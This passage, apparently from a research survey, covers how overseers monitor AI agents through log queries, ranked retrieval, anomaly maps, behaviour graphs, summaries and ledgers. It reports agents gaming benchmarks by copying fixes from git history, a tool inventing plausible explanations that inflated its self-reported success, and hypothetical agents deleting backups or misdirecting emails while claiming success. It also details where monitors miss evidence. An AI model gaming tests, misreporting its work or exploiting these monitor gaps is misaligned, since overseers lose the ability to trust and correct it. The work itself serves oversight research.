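### Templates, wider searches and a way back

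Writing queries in advance avoids errors such as wrong column names and makes the results repeatable, but it limits the monitor to what the people who wrote the queries expected. The two query libraries in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) cover 16 of the roughly 200 attack techniques in ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what intruders do. Someone has to add more queries and log sources before the system can use them.

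*SherAgent* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) describes a compromise developed with the security team of a large internet company. The system starts from an alert and works backward to its cause. At each step, a model fills in a query template, removes irrelevant rows from the results and picks the most promising item to follow next. If a missing log event breaks the trail, the system widens the query. It stores the investigation as a tree so that it can return to an earlier point when a branch leads nowhere.

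In one case, a Python program had contacted a malicious address, but no log recorded which script it was running. The company's older tool, also built on a language model, guessed that a script was involved, but it retrieved every field of every matching record and missed the command that had renamed the script. SherAgent focused its search on the text of the commands, found the renaming, and traced the script to a downloaded file disguised as a text document.

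SherAgent succeeded in 92.2% of investigations in the experiments, 31.1 percentage points more than the older tool. It has since processed 53,849 alerts in live use, and staff who checked 980 of these investigations found that over 96% had succeeded. Every investigation began with an alert, so these figures omit attacks that triggered none and do not measure recall, the share of all relevant events that a search finds. A tool's own reported success rate can also mislead overseers. The older tool reported a much higher rate than the 64.7% that a manual audit confirmed, mainly because it produced false but plausible explanations when it failed to find the real one.

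### When there is no hypothesis

Every method so far requires knowing what to look for, and sometimes nobody knows. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, some agents ran `git log`, a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the official fix from the list. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 called one such action "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after it was given a report describing the exploit. A querying monitor that also considered the command routine would have had no reason to search for it.

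Three existing tools for searching agent transcripts, Docent, Inspect Scout and Transect, are useful once an overseer has a behavior in mind, but the overseer must still decide what to look for. With Docent, built by the research lab Transluce, a user asks a question in ordinary language, and the software turns it into precise criteria, finds matching passages across many transcripts and counts them. Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs scanners that look for predefined problems, such as a misconfigured test environment. Pilditch and colleagues built Transect on top of Inspect Scout, and its users also define the activities they want labeled.

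Hodoscope helps an overseer find the behavior in the first place by comparing groups of runs, such as several models working on the same tasks. It splits each trajectory into single actions, and a model summarizes each action in general terms, leaving out names specific to the project. A second model converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar actions have similar numbers, and an algorithm uses these to place every action on a flat map. The software then calculates, for each group *g* and each point *p* on the map:

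```
difference(g, p) = density of g's actions at p
                   − average density of the other groups' actions at p
```

A high value in one part of the map means that one group does something there that the others rarely do. A person reads a few actions from that part and decides whether they are a problem. For reviewers who prefer a list, Hodoscope ranks the actions. An action ranks high if it lies in a distinctive region and far from the actions already on the list, which keeps near-copies from filling the top places.

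The method led to the discovery of a loophole in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. Hodoscope's map showed that one model, MiniMax-M2.5, spent unusual effort on the project's history, where the removed code was still available. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

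To measure the saving in effort, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in ranked order, to reach the first confirmed case of cheating. They call this the rank to first hit. They calculated it for Commit0, for SWE-bench runs by the model iQuest-Coder, and for ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating:

| Test set | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Random order |
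|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The ranked list cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The comparison between groups, the central idea, made a large difference on only one of the three sets. On the other two, reading a single group's most frequent actions first worked almost as well.

These ranks probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The researchers counted positions within the group they knew contained the cheating, whereas a reviewer without that knowledge would have to work through a list for each group. The rank of the first hit also measures speed rather than recall, so a list that reaches one kind of cheating immediately and never reaches another still gets a perfect score. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when misconduct is equally common in every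 group, and that misconduct in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. A reviewer using the map could easily miss one agent in a thousand that deletes a backup.

An overseer can turn whatever Hodoscope reveals into an ordinary query or add it to a monitor's instructions, but adding it to the instructions can make the monitor less accurate. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the prompts of several monitors and measured each monitor's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.619 to 0.684, but GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger monitor, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. At a threshold where 5% of harmless runs would trigger an alarm, the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made it focus on particular patterns,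 which would mean that a monitor can focus too narrowly on an overseer's hypothesis as well as on its own.

### From human intruders to AI agents

The security results should carry over best to the parts of an investigation that rely on system logs. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that a trajectory may hold one entry for a whole script, so it can omit the machines the script contacts and the programs it starts. In the backup example, run 0522 contains only `run_script tidy.sh`, so the monitor has to connect the trajectory to the storage and configuration logs, much as it would when tracing an intruder.

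An agent is in some respects easier to trace than an intruder. The overseer has the agent's instructions and perhaps its reasoning, and can give every run a number that is recorded in other systems' logs. The search in the example relied heavily on such a number, 9f3c, and few intruders leave an identifier that useful. But not every company has set up its logs this way. Zheng and Yang (2026) note in *TrajectoryDB* that general-purpose logs often lack explicit links between the steps of a session, so investigators may have to infer them from shared text. In a month of records from their own production system, consecutive requests in one workflow were sometimes hours or days apart, so searching a narrow time range is especially likely to miss related requests.

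Filters for agent misbehavior are harder to write than filters for known attacks, because whether an action is wrong can depend on the agent's instructions. Stealing passwords from a server is suspicious in almost any context, and security teams have long lists of such techniques. Cutting `keep_days` to zero is ordinary maintenance unless the prompt forbids it, so a filter would have to connect the change to a free-text instruction that may appear hundreds of steps earlier. Zheng and Yang observe that many questions about agents require a model to interpret text, and that some depend on the order of events. For example, a rule might require an agent to describe an action and wait for the user's approval before carrying it out. Searching for the action returns every run in which it happened, whether or not the user approved, while searching for approvals misses the runs in which the agent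 acted without one.

The three main security tests also differ from everyday monitoring in that every case contains an attack. Their scores indicate how much a monitor might find when there is an attack, but give little idea of how often it would accuse an innocent agent. This gap matters because an overseer searching thousands of ordinary runs would mostly be reading runs without an attack.

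## Retrieval errors: when the right record exists but is not returned

A monitor can miss a relevant record even when its query is good, because the search engine ranks that record too low. The queries in the backup investigation were exact filters, which match fields such as `action` or `request`. But much of an agent's logs is free text, including prompts, messages and script output, where the same event can be worded in many ways. Free text usually calls for ranked search, which scores passages against the query and returns only the best few.

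### From log lines to a ranked list

The engine first splits the logs into chunks, passages short enough to score one by one. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares methods for searching program code, used chunks of 1,000 characters that overlapped by ten lines.

The engine then indexes the chunks by their words, their meaning or both. A keyword index lists the chunks that contain each word. BM25, the standard scoring formula, gives a chunk more credit if it contains the query's words often and if those words are rare in the store. The weight for rarity is roughly:

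```
weight of a word = log(chunks in the store / chunks containing the word)
```

In a store of one million chunks, "backup" might appear in 50,000 and `keep_days` in 100. Their weights would be 3.0 and 9.2, so a match on `keep_days` would count about three times as much as a match on "backup". The command-line tool grep is simpler and finds every line that matches a pattern.

To index by meaning, an embedding model converts each chunk into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called an embedding or vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The model converts the question in the same way, and the engine compares the question's vector *q* with each chunk's vector *c*:

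```
similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)
```

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The engine returns the *k* chunks with the highest scores. In large stores, it often uses a faster, approximate comparison, which can miss a close match.

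### The record in fourteenth place

Suppose the monitor investigating the lost backup asks, "Did an agent delete a customer backup?" Four records in the store are relevant, marked here with an asterisk:

```
rank  score  record
 1*   0.81   cleanup-service deleted /srv/snap/customers-1130.tar
 2    0.79   backup-service created /srv/snap/customers-1201.tar
 3*   0.78   prompt: Free up space on db-04. Do not touch the backups.
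 4-8         five notices about other customer backups
 9*   0.71   tool_call: run_script tidy.sh
10    0.70   backup-service verified /srv/snap/customers-1129.tar
----------   the list ends here when k = 10
11-13        three more notices
14*   0.66   config_change: p-77 keep_days 30 -> 0
```

Precision is the share of returned records that are relevant. With *k* at 10, three of the ten returned records are relevant, so precision is 30%. Recall, the share of relevant records that are returned, is 75%, because the engine returned three of the four relevant records.

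| k | Relevant records returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 75% |
| 14 | 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 100% |

A search with 75% recall can still miss the record that explains why a backup expired, because recall counts every relevant record equally. The monitor also can't calculate recall from its search results, because it doesn't know how many relevant records remain in the store.

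Raising *k* to 50 would fix this case and would use about 25,000 tokens, at 500 tokens a record. But the *k* needed grows with the number of records in the store. Suppose an irrelevant record has one chance in 100,000 of outscoring the settings change. In a store of one million records, about ten irrelevant records will outscore it. Three relevant records also rank above it, so it lands around 14th. In a store of six million, about 60 irrelevant records will outscore it, and it falls to around 64th. If the scores of irrelevant records follow a bell curve, the settings change ranks this low even though it scores more than four standard deviations above their average.

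*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect, known as "drowning in documents". Adding a million mostly irrelevant web passages to a collection of scientific papers reduced recall in the top ten by roughly 20%.

### Why a relevant record scores badly

Keyword search misses records that share no words with the question, such as `keep_days 30 -> 0` when the question is about a deleted backup. *GrepSeek* (2026) describes an agent that searches text with command-line tools, and reports a case where the agent failed because it did not guess the exact form of a name.

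Embeddings handle such differences better, but they can miss details that matter, such as the difference between `customers-1129.tar` and `customers-1130.tar`. Small changes in wording can also change which method works better. Xue and colleagues searched for the file that a programmer had edited in pandas, a data-analysis library, using two descriptions of the same edit. With a plain description of the faulty behavior, keyword search ranked the file first and embeddings ranked it seventh. The programmer's own title contained "DOC" and "docs", so keyword search ranked a documentation file first and the right file eighth, while embeddings ranked the right file first.

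Splitting logs into chunks can separate related steps, as can splitting them into context windows. In run 0417, the instruction and the edit to the test file would fall in different chunks, and neither resembles a violation on its own. Overlapping chunks help only when the related steps are close together. Larger chunks keep more evidence together, but a single vector must then represent many unrelated events, and some embedding models truncate long passages.

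Xue and colleagues tested search methods on the web framework Django, scoring each from 0 to 1 by how near the top it ranked the right files. Embeddings of whole files scored 0.153 below keyword search, while embeddings of 1,000-character chunks scored 0.119 above it. The best chunk size may be different for logs than for code, so an overseer should try several sizes on past incidents where the decisive record is known.

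Near-copies can also fill the list. If the backup service writes a success notice for each of 30 servers every night, those notices could take all ten places. The engine could return one copy of each notice with a count, but it would have to group them carefully. A crude rule would merge the harmless line `keep_days 30 -> 60` with `keep_days 30 -> 0` because they look almost identical.

Even with perfect wording and no duplicates, the engine measures how closely a record resembles the question, which is a poor guide to how much the record matters. A long discussion of backup policy resembles a question about backups more than the record of the settings change does. In one of Xue and colleagues' query sets, embedding search ranked a test file first 59% of the time, compared with 34% for keyword search. Test files describe the behavior in question, but the task was to find the source files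 that the programmer had changed.

A reranker can correct some of these mistakes. The engine returns a longer list, such as 100 candidates, and a second model reads each one alongside the question and reorders them. The second model might recognize that the settings change explains the loss and move that record from 14th place to first. It can't recover a record that the engine left off the list.

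### LIMIT and the dispute over embeddings

Some failures might come from the embeddings themselves. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that vectors of a fixed length can return only a limited number of different sets of results.

Suppose a store holds *n* documents, and any group of *k* of them could be the right answer to some question. Each group needs its own question vector, one that ranks exactly those *k* documents at the top. Suppose also that every right document must outscore every wrong one by at least 2γ, so that small errors do not change the result. The question vectors for any two groups must then be at least 2γ apart, and there is room for only so many of them when each vector has *d* numbers:

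```
number of groups of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

d ≥ log(number of groups) / log(1 + 1/γ)
```

With a million documents and γ at 0.1, a retriever needs at least 12 numbers per vector to be able to return any pair of documents, at least 425 for any group of 100, and at least 3,296 for any group of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096. Weller and colleagues found that even vectors optimized directly on the right answers needed several times more numbers than these minimums.

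The LIMIT dataset tests real models on 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes. Its 1,000 questions take the form "Who likes apples?", and each has exactly two right answers. The answers all come from 46 of the profiles, and the questions cover almost every possible pair of them.

| Search method | Recall in the top 2 | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | 0.8% | 4.8% |
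| Gemini Embed | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (keyword) | 85.7% | 93.6% |

The first three methods store one vector per document. GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model, stores one per token and so keeps more detail. Keyword search (BM25) did best because the questions and profiles used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in a 46-profile version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could read all 46 original profiles at once, answered every question correctly.

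Several 2026 replies dispute that vector length explains these scores. S and colleagues show that five numbers per vector could in principle be enough for LIMIT, because each question has only two right answers. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that the length needed for a nearly optimal margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. Both results concern the best vectors that could exist, whereas a real model has to produce vectors for questions it has never seen.

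*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference on 20 datasets. The researchers left the documents' vectors unchanged and calculated a vector for each question to retrieve its known right answers. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly every dataset, while the vectors that models produced from the questions rarely exceeded 50%. The right answers could usually be found in the index, but the models often failed to convert the question into a vector that would find them.

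Extra training has given mixed results. S and colleagues raised one model's top-10 recall on LIMIT from about 1% to 40%, but its top-100 recall on ordinary web questions fell from 63% to 38%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8% on LIMIT with a different model and training set. Wikum and colleagues trained a larger model that learned its training questions perfectly but had 6.8% recall on new ones, compared with 99.8% for a multi-vector model. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) proves that for some collections single vectors must be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings can stay much smaller.

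LIMIT's profiles are unlike ordinary text because each lists almost 50 unrelated likes, but a chunk of log lines can be just as disjointed. An overseer therefore has good reason to keep a keyword index, even if embeddings work well on ordinary text.

### Keyword search and embeddings inside agents

An agent can change its search terms after seeing the results, which makes up for some of keyword search's weaknesses. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 116 questions about long past conversations and let them search with either grep or embeddings. They tested ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it. When results went straight into the model's context window, grep scored higher than embeddings in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. However, the researchers' own agent software supplied 15 embedding results before the agent began searching,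 so the grep runs that used it were not purely keyword search.

When the software saved results to a file that the agent had to open, embeddings beat grep in five of the ten comparisons. GPT-5.4's score with grep in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. The software mattered about as much as the search method, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with grep in one program and 76.7% in another. An overseer who tests search methods separately from the monitor could therefore choose the wrong method.

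Small models may benefit more from embeddings. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) trained small code-searching agents with either semantic search or grep, and the semantic search agents were better at finding the right files at every stage of training. They could describe the behavior they wanted, while the grep agents had to guess the project's own terms and kept revising their searches. This could matter for a trusted monitor, which often runs on a weaker model.

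Xue and colleagues found that much of the apparent advantage of embeddings over keyword search came from unfair comparisons. On one set of queries, letting keyword search index whole files cut the embeddings' lead from 0.121 to 0.034. When a language model also added likely code terms to the query, keyword search led by 0.081. No method they tried could predict which kind of search would do better on a given query, but merging the two ranked lists beat either one alone. The result held on 539 queries they had set aside for a final test.

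A common way to merge the lists uses only the ranks:

```
merged score = 1 / (60 + rank by keywords) + 1 / (60 + rank by embeddings)
```

The settings change ranks 14th by embeddings. If the keyword query includes "retention" and `keep_days` and ranks the change second, its merged score is 1/62 + 1/74, or 0.030. A backup notice that ranks second by embeddings and 90th by keywords scores 0.023, so the settings change moves ahead of it. These comparisons used code and conversations, so the size of the benefit on logs is uncertain.

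### An approval that nobody requested

No ranking method can return a record of something that never happened. Suppose company rules require an agent to request approval before it shortens a backup policy, and the agent in run 0522 did not ask. The store has no record of that omission, but a search for approval requests still returns its *k* best matches, all of them from other runs or about other matters.

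Finding the missing request requires comparing two lists:

```
  runs that shortened a backup policy
− runs with an approval request before the change
= runs to investigate
```

The comparison works only if both lists are complete, which a top-*k* search does not guarantee. Suppose 1,000 runs shortened a policy and 990 of them had asked first. If the search for requests has 95% recall, it misses about 50 of them. The subtraction then leaves about 60 runs to investigate, only 10 of which broke the rule. If the search for policy changes is incomplete, the comparison misses some violations. An overseer can avoid both problems by logging each request as its own type of event with a run number, so that an exact filter can list them all.

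### AgentMonBench: finding evidence and understanding it

Often no rule specifies which decisions need approval, and the monitor has to judge which ones the user would have wanted to make. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, test this with AgentMonBench, a benchmark with three sets of 100 software tasks:

- SpecGAP removes 484 requirements from task documents. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the shortened documents no longer specify.
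- SilentSwap makes five changes to each program that contradict its documentation but still pass the existing tests. The monitor has to find and explain them.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision that it should have raised with the user.

The researchers also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which reorganizes the material before the monitor judges it. Software builds the graph by fixed rules, without calling a model. It divides the material into pieces of evidence, each with an identifier and a link to its source. In a trajectory, it then groups these pieces into behaviors, each consisting of a demand, the agent's action and the response. It groups related behaviors into scopes and links scopes that are explicitly connected. The monitor reads the behaviors in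 order within each scope, with the latest scope marked as current.

For program code, each behavior consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The monitor chooses which files to inspect, and the software shows it the parts that match the task document, along with everything directly linked to them.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models with and without the graph. Each cell gives the score without it, then with it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

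| Model | SpecGAP: missing requirements identified | SilentSwap: changed code located | FeedbackTrace: evidence found | FeedbackTrace: decision identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.530 → 0.570 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.540 → 0.580 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
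| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.480 → 0.600 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.540 → 0.600 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.340 → 0.370 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.550 → 0.610 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.510 → 0.570 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

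The graph helped every model locate changed code and find evidence, but it helped them less to interpret what they found. GPT-5.6 Terra found evidence in four more sessions with the graph, yet its score for identifying the decision fell from 0.513 to 0.508, a drop of half a session out of 100 that could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example. On SilentSwap, its score for locating the changed code rose from 0.464 to 0.671, while its score for explaining the changes stayed at 0.598. The scoring may hide some improvement, because a model gets no credit for its explanations unless it fully explains at least four of the five changes in a program.

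A monitor can find the right evidence without identifying the agent's decision, because finding evidence requires much less than interpreting it. In FeedbackTrace, a monitor gets credit for evidence if it cites just one of the right pieces. To identify the decision, it must also describe what the agent chose, how that affected the task and what the user should confirm. For example, an agent cleaning up a session might delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. A monitor that cites the deletion but calls it routine cleanup would get credit for the evidence but not for identifying the decision.

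Sun and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the scores probably understate what the models can do. The FeedbackTrace sessions are short, averaging about 54,000 tokens, and without the graph the monitor received the whole history. Even so, three of the models found evidence at an average rate of 0.667 on the shortest third of sessions and 0.422 on the longest third. Adding the graph raised the rate on the longest third by 0.108. Building the graph takes no model calls, so an overseer could probably build one for every run in a telemetry store, but the monitor would still need a way to choose which graphs to read.

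## Summaries and ledgers: what is lost when logs are shortened

A monitor that can't read every log in full can read a shortened version of each one. When a log is too long to summarize in one pass, the usual method is hierarchical summarization. A model splits the log into segments, summarizes each segment, then summarizes the summaries, repeating until the text is short enough. A log of 3 million tokens could become 30 segments of 100,000 tokens each, then 30 summaries of 1,000 tokens each, then a single summary of 1,000 tokens.

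### An address lost at the second level

Suppose a user asks an agent to email some invoices to an accountant, and the agent sends them to a similar address at a different domain:

```
LOG       step   1   prompt     Email the October invoices to priya@harlow.example.
          step 212   tool_call  send_email to=priya@harlow-tax.example file=october.zip
          step 213   message    Your accountant now has the invoices.
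```

LEVEL 1   segment 1  The user asked for the October invoices to go to priya@harlow.example.
          segment 2  The agent found 31 invoices and corrected two of them.
          segment 3  The agent emailed october.zip to priya@harlow-tax.example.

LEVEL 2   whole run  The agent corrected two October invoices and emailed all 31.
```

A monitor reading the first-level summaries could notice that the two addresses differ. The second-level summary is accurate but contains neither address. It would be the same if the agent had used the right address, so a monitor that reads only that summary has to give both runs the same verdict. Adding a third level or a better model at the top would not help, because each summarizer reads only the text from the level below.

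Losses compound across levels, as they do across the five stages of monitoring. If each level independently keeps 90% of the addresses that reach it, both addresses survive two levels 66% of the time.

The hierarchical monitor in *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) could lose the request in this way. Its first layer reads each raw segment alongside the user's request, but the prompt for later layers contains only the summaries from the layer below. Repeating the request at every layer would preserve it, but a later summary could still drop the address that the agent used. In *Don't Scroll Back*, Min and Song (2026) similarly criticize hierarchical summaries of long chats for favoring the overall picture over the details needed to interpret a particular passage.

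### Omission, distortion and adoption

The second-level summary of the invoice run omits a fact that the monitor needs. A summary can also distort a fact, as in "The agent emailed the invoices to priya@harlow.example." A summarizer could easily make this mistake, since two nearly identical addresses look like one address and a typo. Or a summary can repeat the agent's own account as fact, as in "The accountant now has the invoices," when the only basis for that claim is the agent's message at step 213.

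An overseer can find distortions by comparing each statement in a summary with the log. The same comparison may miss adoption, because the log does contain the agent's claim. To prevent adoption, the summarizer has to attribute claims ("the agent told the user that the accountant had the invoices") and keep them separate from what the tools returned. Omissions take the most work to find. Everything in the summary may be true, so someone has to start from the log and check whether each important fact is in the summary.

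Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that merging summaries level by level can amplify details that a model made up. On legal documents and stories, they got better results by adding passages from the source when merging. For a monitor, this would mean giving the second-level summarizer the original email call as well as the summary of segment 3.

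*No One Monitor Fits All*, a comparison of monitoring strategies, reports that giving judges more context sometimes made them worse, because the agent's reasoning could mislead them on tasks where the agent had gamed its score. Averaged over all models, judges did best when they saw only the arguments of debating models, not the trajectory. These judges read the agent's reasoning directly, but a summarizer that reads it could be misled too, and would then pass on the agent's justification without the context that might expose it.

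### Anthropic's two-level summaries and what followed

Anthropic brought hierarchical summarization to AI monitoring after it released Claude's computer use feature in October 2024. It aimed to catch misuse by users rather than misconduct by the model. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a classifier that scores one interaction at a time can't distinguish the two.

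The first level summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens on the user's intent and any real-world outcomes, so hundreds of summaries fit in one context window. The second level typically combines all the summaries from one user into a report on usage patterns and possible harms, with a harm rating and citations to representative interactions. The model also had instructions to flag obvious harms outside the listed categories, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover.

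Anthropic staff compared first-level summaries with the originals and judged that 96% were accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Those totals include summaries rated "mostly" complete, which could have minor gaps. A missing address might count as a minor gap, but it would matter to someone checking recipients.

Second-level summaries were harder to check. When a reviewer agreed that a summary suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This shows how often an alarming summary was right, but it gives little information about harmful use that a summary made look ordinary, because those summaries did not get the same check.

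Researchers have since applied the method to agents' own behavior. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's play changed during training on the strategy game Diplomacy. A summarizer cut each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed the 36 summaries from each training batch into one of about 10,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 used the batch summaries to propose 14 hypotheses about what had changed.

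Three developers of the game environment rated these hypotheses 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness on average, but only 3 of the 14 significantly helped a model tell early play from late play. That test used 250-token excerpts, which may be too short to show a long-term strategy. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a summary as reliable just because experts find it useful.

*TRACE* (2026) uses one component to compress the trajectory into an internal representation, which then guides a second component in judging the full trajectory. *TRACE* was more accurate than monitors that classified single steps or retrieved passages, and its advantage tended to grow as trajectories got longer. But because the second component still has to process the trajectory, the method does not give an overseer a short record to store and reuse.

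### Write Once, Check Many

An overseer often thinks of a new rule after the runs are over, for instance after an incident. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short record written before the rule exists could replace the trajectory. A writer model reads each trajectory once, without seeing any rule, and writes a ledger of facts. Later, a reader model gets the ledger and one rule, but never the trajectory, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The writer has instructions to leave out judgments, so the reader should have no earlier verdict to copy.

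The researchers compared a structured ledger with a narrative one. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a list of actions that changed something, a comparison of identifiers and a list of the user's constraints. The narrative ledger describes every action in chronological order, with its targets, amounts and outcomes, in about 1,100 tokens. Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small open model, both wrote and read the ledgers.

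The 900 trajectories came in equal parts from three benchmarks. In half of the runs chosen from SHADE-Arena, the agent completed a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. Agents handle airline and retail customers in τ-bench, and telecom customers who also use tools in τ²-bench. Some rules forbid a single action, such as completing a purchase, and others reword those same rules without tool names. A third kind combines several facts, such as a limit on total payments. Scripts determined the correct verdicts from the tool records.

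The table gives the AUC for each set of rules. In the last column, the reader had a list of actions that ordinary software had extracted by fixed rules.

| Rules | Narrative ledger, 12B reader | Full trajectory, 12B reader | Full trajectory, 31B reader | Extracted list, 12B reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, single action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 | 0.802 |
| SHADE-Arena, reworded | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 | 0.800 |
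| SHADE-Arena, several facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.624 |
| τ-bench, single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.963 |
| τ-bench, reworded | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 | 0.932 |
| τ-bench, several facts | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 | 0.496 |
| τ²-bench, single action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| τ²-bench, reworded | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 | 0.980 |

The same 12B model was significantly more accurate when it read the narrative ledger instead of the full trajectory on four of the eight sets, with no significant difference on the other four. On the SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, the 12B model with the ledger scored 0.777, higher than the 0.713 of a 31B model reading the full trajectory.

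Most of the gain on that set came from one rule, which forbids emailing any address the user did not mention. The agent with the invoices would have broken it. On this rule, the ledger reader scored 0.840, while the 12B model scored 0.591 and the 31B model 0.630 when they read full trajectories. Of 93 violations, the ledger reader missed 20 and the 31B model missed 69. The 12B model missed only 6 when it read full trajectories, but it also flagged 198 of the 207 runs that followed the rule.

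A model can do better with less information because reading a long record is itself unreliable. When the researchers gave the reader the full action log after the ledger, its score on the same set fell from 0.777 to 0.691, although it still had everything in the ledger. And when the 12B model had to list the relevant actions in the trajectory before deciding, its accuracy was no longer significantly different from the ledger reader's. Much of the ledger's advantage therefore probably comes from putting the relevant facts close together. Listing the actions first has a similar effect, but it takes about 30,000 tokens per check instead of 2,100.

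The narrative ledger also kept more detail than the structured one. In an audit of 611 actions that had a recipient, amount or file name, the narrative ledger kept this detail with the action 71% of the time, and the structured ledger 30%. One structured ledger reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to apply a spending rule. Omission was a greater danger than invention, at least for email addresses, since 99.8% of the addresses in the narrative ledgers appeared in the original trajectories.

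### When a ledger pays for itself

A ledger costs more than rereading if the overseer has only one rule to check, but it becomes cheaper once the number of checks, *k*, is large enough:

```
k > tokens to write the ledger / (tokens to check the trajectory − tokens to check the ledger)

  = 31,860 / (30,050 − 2,120)  ≈  1.14
```

With these SHADE-Arena averages, a ledger uses fewer tokens in total than rereading from the second check onward. Eight checks take about 48,800 tokens per trajectory with a ledger and 240,400 with rereading, about five times as many. The τ²-bench trajectories are much shorter, so the ledger uses fewer tokens only from the third check onward.

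This calculation uses the same price for all tokens, although generated tokens usually cost more than input tokens. If they cost four times as much, the break-even point on τ²-bench rises to five checks, and the saving on five checks falls from 30% to about 7%. Ledgers save the most when rules arrive one at a time, because an overseer who already has all the rules can check them in one reading. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules about calendar tasks into a single prompt, rereading was about as accurate as a ledger and cost about the same.

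### Evidence missing from the ledgers

On 159 trajectories of agents operating computers, the narrative ledger scored 0.770 and the structured ledger 0.743, compared with 0.896 for the same 12B model on the full trajectory. The evidence was in file contents and command output, which made up most of the text.

Nagarajan and colleagues examined 20 attacks that the 12B model caught in the full trajectory but missed in the structured ledger. In eight cases, the ledger lacked the evidence, such as a falsified salary. In six, the ledger contained the evidence but the model missed it, even though one ledger stated a salary change word for word. The other six had various causes, including one case in which the ledger wrongly recorded a false figure as something the user had required. Adding the agent's state-changing actions and their results back to the ledger raised the score to 0.855, but it also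 increased the length to 14,900 tokens, not far below the full trajectory's 16,800.

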